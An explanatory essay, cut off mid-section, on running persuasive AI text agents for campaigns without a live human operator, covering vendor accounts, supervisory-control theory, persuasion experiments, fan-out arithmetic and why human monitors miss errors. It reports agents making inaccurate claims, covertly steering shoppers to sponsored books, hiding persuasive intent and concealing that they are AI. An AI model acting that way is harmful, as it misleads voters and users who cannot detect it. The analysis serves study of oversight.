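# Running persuasive AI agents without a live human operator

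## What does it mean to run a persuasive agent without a live operator?

A persuasive agent is a conversational AI system that an organisation or a person deploys to change someone's beliefs, intentions or behaviour. Businesses use such agents to sell, charities to raise money and political campaigns to win votes. Most run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, which composes each reply from the conversation so far and any instructions and documents the agent's owner has supplied. This is the main difference from older automated persuasion, such as form letters and recorded phone calls, which someone at the campaign checked before they went out. Nobody can check an agent's replies before the conversation starts, because each reply depends on what the other person writes. In a growing number of cases, nobody can intervene once the conversation has begun.

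### Campaign text agents in the 2026 midterms

A fair number of American campaigns began using persuasive agents before the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly by text message. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports figures from one vendor, Vector Political. By mid-July the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who engage exchange ten texts or more. Some talk to the agent for hours. A 5 per cent response rate to 2.5 million texts would produce 125,000 replies, far more than the number of conversations, presumably because one person gets several texts and because a reply of "stop" isn't counted as a conversation.

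CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a campaign sets up such an agent by giving it approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The agent can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted more people to feel that his campaign had listened to them.

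Convos, another vendor, ran an agent before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. It texted more than 1.1 million voters for an outside group, Defend Our Courts, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told Javaid that its agents answer within 30 seconds, in any language. He told Deseret News (2026) that recipients can write back at any hour, with any question about the campaign, until it ends.

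Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when the recipient answers. At Convos, however, the agent itself sends the "starter texts", according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. In April a Republican operative told Axios, for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that agents persuading voters by phone were on the horizon. A phone call would leave a supervisor even less time to react than a text does.

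People still monitor some of what these agents do. In June 2026 the texting company Subtext announced IONCandidate, an agent it offers with the AI firm aKillion. The agent replies in the candidate's voice and, by the company's account, requires no "manual oversight". But it routes sensitive or complex conversations to a human staffer when needed, and it adds every exchange to the voter's file. In *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, published in Campaigns & Elections, Carroll says agents should create records that staff can review, and should stop and hand over to a person when a voter asks something sensitive or unexpected. This is a recommendation to the industry, so it is weaker evidence than a description of what campaigns do. According to the notes to a Tech Talks Daily podcast interview with Carroll (2026), Convos puts urgent conversations first and runs several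 validation checks.

Software picks out the conversations that most need a person in Subtext's product, and apparently in Convos' too. Neither company says in these accounts how many staff are on duty, or whether a staffer can look into a live conversation that the software has not picked out. Campaigns are unlikely to provide these details, since Santalucia and other vendors told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to go public.

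### Deployers, operators and four arrangements

The deployer is the organisation or person who releases the agent and is responsible for it. In Wisconsin that was Defend Our Courts, which sent the texts using software from Convos. The texts promoted Judge Chris Taylor, whose campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control outside groups. Carroll's rule for campaigns, in Campaigns & Elections, is that if AI answers a voter, "the campaign owns that answer". By that rule, Defend Our Courts is responsible for what the agent told voters, even if a mistake began in Convos's software.

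An agent counts as persuasive if someone deploys it to persuade people. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that general-purpose chatbots recommended candidates to people who asked and got voting facts wrong. Those chatbots may well have changed votes, but nobody released them for that purpose, so they fall outside the definition. The Wisconsin assistant meets it even when it only answers a question about Taylor's record, because a group that wanted Taylor to win deployed it.

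A live operator is a person who can see a conversation while it is happening and can change or end it. A staffer who reads the transcript the next morning is not a live operator, because the conversation is already over. Neither is an engineer who can shut down the whole system but can't see the conversations, because they have no way of knowing when to do it.

Deployers can involve people in an agent's work in four ways. The most cautious is message approval, where the agent drafts messages and a person decides what to send. RumbleUp, a campaign texting company, sells a drafting tool of this kind, and its *Introducing AI Assist* calls human intervention in every suggested message essential. A speaker for Quiller, an AI tool that helps campaigns with content, took the same position in Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot*, at least for "these early years of AI".

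Under live supervision, the agent sends its own messages while a person watches and can take over. Salesmessage, which makes a business texting tool rather than a campaign one, advertises this kind of control in *Take Full Control of Your AI Agents at Every Stage*. Staff can select a contact from a list of active sessions and stop the AI conversation.

With later review, the agent converses alone and people read the records afterwards, though they may read only a summary. Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for public office, reached voters through an AI phone caller named Ashley, and software can record and transcribe every call of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* describes how generative AI condenses transcripts that a campaign might never finish reading into a list of takeaways. Convos also gives campaigns detailed information on the most common questions and frustrations, Carroll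 told Deseret News. Because these summaries are about the voters, they could easily show no sign of a false answer from the agent.

Finally there is no review: the records may exist, but nobody looks.

Unattended deployment means running an agent with no live operator, whether or not people review the records later. Deployments with later review are included because the review can come too late to help the person in the conversation. Suppose an agent gives out the wrong closing time for the polls on election day, and a reviewer finds the error that evening and corrects the material. The correction closes the exposure window, which is the time between the start of a fault and the moment it stops reaching people, but a voter who arrived too late has still lost the chance to vote.

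Some agents can escalate a conversation by passing it to a person, so the same product can have both attended and unattended conversations. An IONCandidate conversation becomes attended when a staffer receives it. If the software never flags a conversation as sensitive, the conversation never has an operator, unless staff have another way to join. It is therefore safer to classify each conversation than the product as a whole.

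Having a screen full of live conversations does not make someone the operator of all of them, either. *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, also by Carroll and published in Campaigns & Elections, describes how a few staff handle the early replies easily, until hundreds turn into thousands. One voter wants a polling location, another disputes a policy, and a third is trying to opt out without using the standard keyword. *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), by Carroll's co-founder Andrew Missey, gives the example of 100,000 texts that bring 20,000 replies. At one minute per reply, one person would need about 333 hours to read them. Researchers call the number of systems or conversations that one person can supervise the fan-out. A deployer who exceeds it has unattended conversations, even if the staffing plan assigns someone to them.

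### What a supervisor does

Engineers studied this arrangement, which they call supervisory control, long before chatbots. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, by Sheridan and Hennessy, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains them using the example of airline pilots, who leave most of the direct control of a modern aircraft to automation. The same tasks apply to supervising a text agent, with "instruct" used here for what Olson calls teaching.

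| Task | The pilot | The deployer of a text agent | With no live operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chooses an autopilot mode and the limits on it | Chooses the audience, the aims and the forbidden topics | Survives |
| Instruct | Enters heading, altitude and route | Loads approved material and instructions | Survives |
| Monitor | Checks the instruments for deviations | Follows conversations as they happen | Disappears as a human task |
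| Intervene | Corrects or disengages the autopilot | Changes or ends a conversation | Disappears as a human task |
| Learn | Applies the lessons to later flights | Revises the material after reading the records | Survives only if people review the records |

Software has to fill the two roles a live operator would have filled, and the deployer has to set it up beforehand. A trip condition is a measurable threshold that triggers an automatic stop when crossed. A kill switch carries out the stop, for one conversation or a whole deployment. The agent then enters a fallback state, which is a safe condition such as ending the conversation and giving the person a human contact. The deployer also has to plan more, including setting scope limits on whom the agent talks to, about what, for how long and with what powers, because no one will be there to make an exception or notice that one is needed.

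The remaining tasks can also go wrong, in ways Olson describes. Plans fail when pilots misunderstand how the automation will respond to them. Instructions fail through data-entry errors, which can be hard to notice because navigation data entered before taxiing may have no effect until many hours into the flight. A campaign that loads the polling places from the last election has made the same kind of error, which has no effect until a voter asks where to vote. Unlike the campaign's staff, though, the pilot is still present when the error takes effect. Learning fails when people draw the wrong lesson from experience or none at all, which is a danger for a deployer who sees only summaries of voters' concerns.

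Olson also reports that under automation, pilots took fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to act when action was required. In an unattended deployment, such failures to act follow from the deployer's decision to have nobody on duty, rather than from an operator's lapse. How much protection the deployer gives up is less clear than it seems, because psychological research cited by Olson finds that people are rather poor monitors.

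### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, offers a finer measure of how much control a person has handed over, using a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own criteria call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

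Message approval is level 5. A level 6 text agent would briefly hold each reply so that a supervisor could block it. It could hold a reply for no more than 30 seconds at the speed Convos advertises. Later review is close to level 8. An agent that brings in a person only when its own software flags a conversation is near level 9 during that conversation.

The scale fits this case only loosely. It covers whether the computer informs the person but not how soon, which matters most here. A supervisor who sees each message as it goes out and a manager who receives the log a week later could both belong at level 7, but only the supervisor can help the voter during the conversation.

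*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, replaced the single number with a profile that gives a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This suits text agents better. RumbleUp's tool, for example, automates much of the drafting and none of the sending. A deployer could also let software answer routine questions alone but require a person to approve every message about where or when to vote. The profile also shows that deciding which conversations are sensitive enough to escalate is itself analysis, which the software does in a product such as IONCandidate.

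### Defensible compared with what, and to whom?

Whether a deployer can defend running an agent unattended depends heavily on the alternative. Comparing it with the same agent under supervision isolates the effect of the live operator. Without the operator, the deployer can reach more people and saves wages, but the people in the conversations suffer any errors and harms the operator would have caught.

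Agents can also be compared with human volunteers, whom campaigns do not supervise text by text either. Scale to Win's *Using Message Review*, a help page for a texting platform, shows administrators how to search through texters' conversations and reassign them. But a volunteer can see the conversation and change or end it, so the volunteer is already an operator in the sense used here. Volunteers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas one wrong entry in an agent's material can cause the same mistake wherever the question comes up. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, told Javaid that the risks of generative AI texting outweigh the benefits, partly because people can lead a chatbot into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice. Rifkin's company has a commercial interest in human texters, as Carroll's has in agents.

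The last alternative is no reply, or no campaign at all. Vendors make this comparison when they point to the thousands of texts that staff would never have answered, but it favors the agent less than they suppose. For a voter who asks where to vote, silence is worse than a right answer but better than a wrong one, because a voter who gets no reply will at least look elsewhere. Carroll concedes in Campaigns & Elections that a flawed answer to such a question is far harder to detect than a fabricated ad, and far more likely to push someone out of the democratic process. An agent that promotes a side also puts persuasive pressure on voters, and early research suggests that this pressure can work.

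Subtext offers response rates, donations and an opt-out rate below 1 per cent as evidence for its product. A campaign deciding whether to buy would want those numbers, but they are not much use to someone like Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who told Javaid that even with an AI that claims to give good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that." The recipients are owed a defence of the practice too, because they did not choose it and are the first to be harmed when it fails. Failures also harm others, including the candidate in whose name an outside group is texting and everyone who lives with the election result.

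Running a persuasive agent with no one able to step in adds risk. The deployer could instead supervise the agent, use a human persuader or leave people alone. The question is whether the deployer can justify the added risk to the people the agent talks to and to others whom the outcome affects. It has to be asked about particular agents, people and subjects.

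## How strongly do these agents persuade, and what harm can go unnoticed?

Supervising persuasive agents matters much more if they change the minds of the people they talk to. Several large experiments since late 2025 have found that they do, at least among paid participants. Almost all of this evidence comes from online surveys, and the few results from real deployments conflict.

### How far a conversation moves people

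*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the shift was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly everyone moving a little could produce the same average, so the result doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred switched sides.

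The wording of the instructions made a large difference. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more. Post-training (further training after a model's main training) raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. In one version, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, then sent the best of at least twelve candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect that open-source models had without it.

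Model size and personal data mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's main training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a small campaign with modest technical help could build a strongly persuasive agent. The researchers estimate that an agent with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points and initial opponents by 26.1. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2025, so campaigns can probably buy better ones now.

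*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in conditions closer to an actual campaign. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary *Nature* published alongside the study, reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. By comparison, it says, political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. AIhub reports that the pro-Harris model had its largest effect on likely Trump voters, moving them 3.9 points when it talked about policy.

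The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found larger effects. Canadians who talked to the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the equivalent figure was 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. These figures compare people whom two models pushed in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect of one agent alone. Compared with their own earlier answers, participants shifted 5 points towards Carney and, in the American experiment, 2 points towards Harris. Much of the effect again depended on facts. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre model to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting intentions fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

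*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people, the obvious alternative to an agent, are less persuasive. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research on them. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Its advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies that averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited its replies to about 50 words and slowed them to a minute and a half each, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Text messages are short, so a campaign's agent probably performs more like this restricted version, which would still make it as persuasive as some of the best debaters in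 the world.

### Outside the laboratory

Some researchers have found that conversation adds very little to persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared a single generic argument from a language model with tailored messages and interactive chats on controversial issues in the United States, and found that all of them worked about equally well. The shifts were roughly 2.5 to 4 points, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), and motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing, was often the weakest technique.

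This conflicts only partly with the *Science* study. Tailoring added almost nothing there too, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and swapping experiences, did worse than a bare instruction to persuade. The disagreement is about conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Conversation may help when the model uses it to supply more facts, and do little when the model uses it to draw the other person out. But even on the figures most favourable to conversation, a fixed text could achieve about two thirds of the effect, and somebody could have read and corrected that text before it went out. A deployer who defends an unattended agent by its results should therefore count only the remaining third.

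Researchers can pay people to take part, but campaigns also have to get their attention. In Wisconsin, about 10,000 people wrote back to Defend Our Courts, roughly one in a hundred of the voters it texted. If all of them had shifted as the Americans did in the Harris experiment, the agent would have gained about 200 votes. The Canadian figures would give 500 to 700. Judge Taylor won by a large margin, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, so neither gain would have changed the result, although either could in a close local race. The actual effect is unknown, because the published figures count conversations and don't compare those voters with similar voters the group didn't contact. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI canvassing agent from the 2026 campaigns.

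Cost may determine how widely campaigns use these agents. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes two survey experiments that estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The traditional methods were still easier to expand.

Voters may also discount an agent that openly takes a side. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was biased. But the AI in Lin's experiments persuaded participants even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, they knew it would try to. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot around a real vote and found no clear effect on self-reported turnout or on which way people voted. Their chatbot was neutral, so this is weak evidence about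 one designed to persuade.

Debt collection offers harder evidence because lenders can count the money they recover. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at collecting from borrowers who had fallen behind. Bringing in human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. Choi and colleagues suspect that borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Yet *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that, in two randomised field experiments at a loan collection firm, AI agents outperformed human workers by 49 to 94 per cent when the AI displayed an emotion that suited the situation. The firm did not tell borrowers they were dealing with an AI, which may explain part of the difference.

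Asking people to pay money they owe is also a different task from arguing about a judge. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a more political task in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, where models tried to get participants to sign petitions, under instructions not to reveal that they were persuading. The models did move people to act, but conversations packed with information, the kind that best changes opinions, were less effective at this, according to the summary in the study of debaters and canvassers by Hackenburg and colleagues. The effect on people's opinions is therefore a poor guide to the effect on their actions. In the study of debaters and canvassers, participants could also donate up to £1 of their payment to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21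 pence more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more, though the sums were small and came from money the researchers had just given them. These results suggest that an agent's effect in the field could be anywhere from nothing to several points, and that a deployer can't reliably predict it from a laboratory figure.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Changing someone's mind does not harm them if the argument is sound, but the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a language model that could search the web. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate,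 compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The reward model made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

An agent with every setting chosen for persuasion would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or almost seven, would be inaccurate. In the average condition, agents made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

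Making false claims does not appear to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Instead, models seem to make more mistakes when they have to produce more claims. This is a bigger problem for honest deployers than for dishonest ones, because a campaign that doesn't want to deceive anyone can still end up making inaccurate claims simply by asking for a persuasive agent.

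The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is only a tendency. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and barely changed their persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

Lin's models made factual errors despite instructions to stick to facts, and did so more often when they argued for candidates on the right. The automated checker marked passages down for being one-sided as well as for being false, so a low accuracy score doesn't always mean a false claim. One pro-Trump message described a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a school voucher. It scored 20 out of 100, mainly for ignoring other points of view, and the written assessment never addressed whether the mother existed. A clearer error was a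 pro-Harris message's statement that Harris "supports Medicare for All", a policy she had already dropped. Lin and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by 5.6 points with each successive message, mostly because the pro-Trump model improved. If campaign agents behave the same way, a voter who stops after one question gets the least accurate part of the conversation.

### Why nobody complains

When a cash machine swallows a card, the customer is angry within a minute, because they know what the machine should have done and can see that it hasn't. If an agent tells a voter that Harris supports Medicare for All, the voter won't notice the error or complain, because the claim was once true and still sounds true.

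In their experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A low number of complaints, or a low opt-out rate like the one Subtext advertises, is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is telling the truth.

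An agent can also mislead people without telling them anything false. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers pick a book using either an ordinary search page or a chat with one of five leading models. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

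| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, unlabelled, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

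The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually promoted, and participants who noticed no steering score zero. Moving from search to chat made little difference unless the model was set up to sell. When it was, participants chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the label than without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Neither requires a false statement, and outright fabrication was rare, so a fact-checker could approve every line of the conversation without noticing the uneven treatment. A political agent could similarly answer every question about its own candidate warmly and every question about the opponent indifferently.

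The shoppers did not feel cheated either. Those who used a chat rated the experience more highly than those who used search. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and again offered a dollar instead of the book, the share of people keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the conditions with active persuasion. Perhaps the books were good enough, and the harm from a cheap novel is slight in any case. But the small drop also suggests that telling people about the promotion afterwards undoes little of its effect.

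The deployer's own figures may also be a poor guide, since they can improve while the harm grows. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were 12.5 points less accurate. A campaign that compared the two only on persuasion would have switched to the newer one and recorded the change as progress. It would have needed a separate check to notice the drop in accuracy, and how much of the inaccuracy software can catch is another question.

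Choi's lender was better able to detect harm. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments. This small, delayed failure came to light because the lender was losing money and there was a comparison group of borrowers whom only humans had called. When an agent misleads a voter, the voter and perhaps the losing candidate are harmed, while the campaign that holds the records benefits.

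Human canvassers also mislead people, who don't complain either, but a resident who knows better may correct a canvasser, who will probably remember the correction at the next house. An agent corrected in one conversation repeats the error in the next unless somebody reads the record and changes its material.

These effects partly fade with time. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, as did about a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a campaign needs the effect to last only until the polls close, and the Wisconsin agent held all of its conversations in under three weeks. A shopper who discovers that the advice was flawed can return a book, but a voter who discovers this can't change a vote already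 cast. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can work out afterwards which votes the agent changed.

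## How much protection does a live operator give?

A voter usually can't tell when an agent has given a wrong answer, so somebody else has to notice. A live operator can help, but only if they reach the conversation before it ends, recognise the problem and can still do something useful about it. Studies of how well people do this mostly cover drones, coding tools and customer service rather than politics, and their results are less reassuring than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

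### How many conversations can one person supervise?

The arithmetic of fan-out comes from robotics. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* worked out an equation for how many robots one person can operate at once. The usual formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can run unaided before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The operator can attend to other robots while one runs unaided, so the fan-out is NT divided by IT, plus one.

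Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that robots also have to wait. Sometimes the operator is busy with another robot, and sometimes the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. They added this wait time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The same calculation works for conversations. Suppose an agent can run for 20 minutes before a conversation needs help, and the operator then takes 4 minutes to read back through it, find the problem and fix it. If no conversation has to wait, one operator can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 conversations. If each one waits 4 minutes, the number falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5. With 1,000 conversations open at once, the deployer would need 167 operators without the waits and 286 with them.

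| Minutes unaided (NT) | Minutes to intervene (IT) | Minutes waiting (WT) | Conversations per operator | Operators for 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 118 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 167 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 286 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 2.7 | 375 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 616 |

The protection a live operator gives depends heavily on the neglect time, which nobody really knows for a persuasive agent. It depends on what the deployer counts as acceptable. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim. A deployer who accepts this error rate may set the neglect time at the length of the whole conversation. Otherwise, the agent needs help in most conversations, and the deployer will probably be near the bottom of the table.

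Even so, an ordinary campaign could probably afford live supervision. Vector Political's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by mid-July come to 100 to 150 a day. If each stayed open for an hour, and they were spread evenly over a twelve-hour day, 8 to 12 would be open at once, which is work for three or four people. On the same assumptions, the Wisconsin agent would have needed about a dozen people. The even spread is the weak assumption, because replies tend to bunch after a campaign sends out a batch of texts, and a small team would fall behind then.

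Cummings and Mitchell also stress that their formula gives an upper limit, not a forecast. An operator who spends 4 minutes on each of six conversations is busy for the whole of each 24-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, this operator could supervise about four conversations.

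To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, an easier one with 7 changes of plan and a harder one with 13. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much help the software gave. A cut of that size would bring the six conversations in the example down to between two and four. Queues caused less of the waiting than operators failing to realise that a drone needed them, which accounted for 63 per cent of it in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

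The loss was smallest, at 36 per cent, when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with software that highlighted upcoming bottlenecks and recommended ways to avoid them. They fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so this result may not hold up, but it should worry anyone designing a dashboard for chat supervisors.

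People also misjudge how long they can safely look away. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. The more operators misjudged how long a robot could run alone, the further the number they managed fell below the theoretical limit. An operator watching a persuasive agent has little basis for judging how long it can run alone, because its errors sound much like its correct answers.

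The formula breaks down when one fault affects every conversation at once. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the assumptions behind the original version: requests for help arrive one at a time, the operator meets each one instantly, and the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention. Adding an average wait corrects for ordinary queues, but it doesn't help if a campaign has loaded the wrong closing time for the polls and hundreds of voters ask about it in the last hour. All of those conversations need help immediately, so the neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one, which means the deployer would need one operator for each conversation.

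An operator who still has six of these conversations to deal with will take 20 minutes to get through the first five. By then, the voter in the last one may have left for the polling station or decided not to vote. The sensible response is to correct the shared material or stop the whole deployment. One person can do either, but only after somebody realises that the conversations have the same fault.

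Dividing the work among many operators makes this harder. If the fault comes up in one conversation in fifty, it affects 20 of the 1,000. At most 20 of the 167 operators will see it, and most of those will see it only once. Each could correct it, feel they had done their job and move on, while the agent repeats the mistake in conversations nobody is watching closely. Operators therefore need a way to report faults to each other, and one person needs the authority to act on the reports.

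### Does the operator notice?

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the ironies of automation. The central one, as summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most. A staffer who answers voters every day knows which polling places have moved and which questions tend to cause trouble, but may no longer know after two months of watching an agent answer instead.

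Bainbridge's argument is about long-term effects on people, but attention can lapse much sooner. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the software missed.

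*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 participants. For half of them, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told all the participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

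People with the changeable software were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions the software missed. Those with the consistent software kept catching few of them, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes across the two experiments. Surprisingly, people with consistently good software did no worse than people with consistently mediocre software. The consistency itself seemed to dull their attention. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to consistent software improved but still did not catch up.

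An agent that makes the same few mistakes week after week puts its operator in the position of the people who did badly. More experience may not help. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds complacency in both experts and beginners and concludes that practice alone does not overcome it. A deployer could try to imitate the changeable software by adding test conversations with known errors to the operator's queue, which would also show how many of those errors the operator catches.

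A result from 1993 favours live supervision. People whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. An operator with a handful of conversations and no other duties might therefore do much better than one who is also answering emails. But the comparison overstates how well the operator would do, because a false statement about a candidate's record isn't visibly wrong in the way that a pointer out of range is.

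Programming offers a closer parallel, since faulty code can also look good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a written requirement in two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

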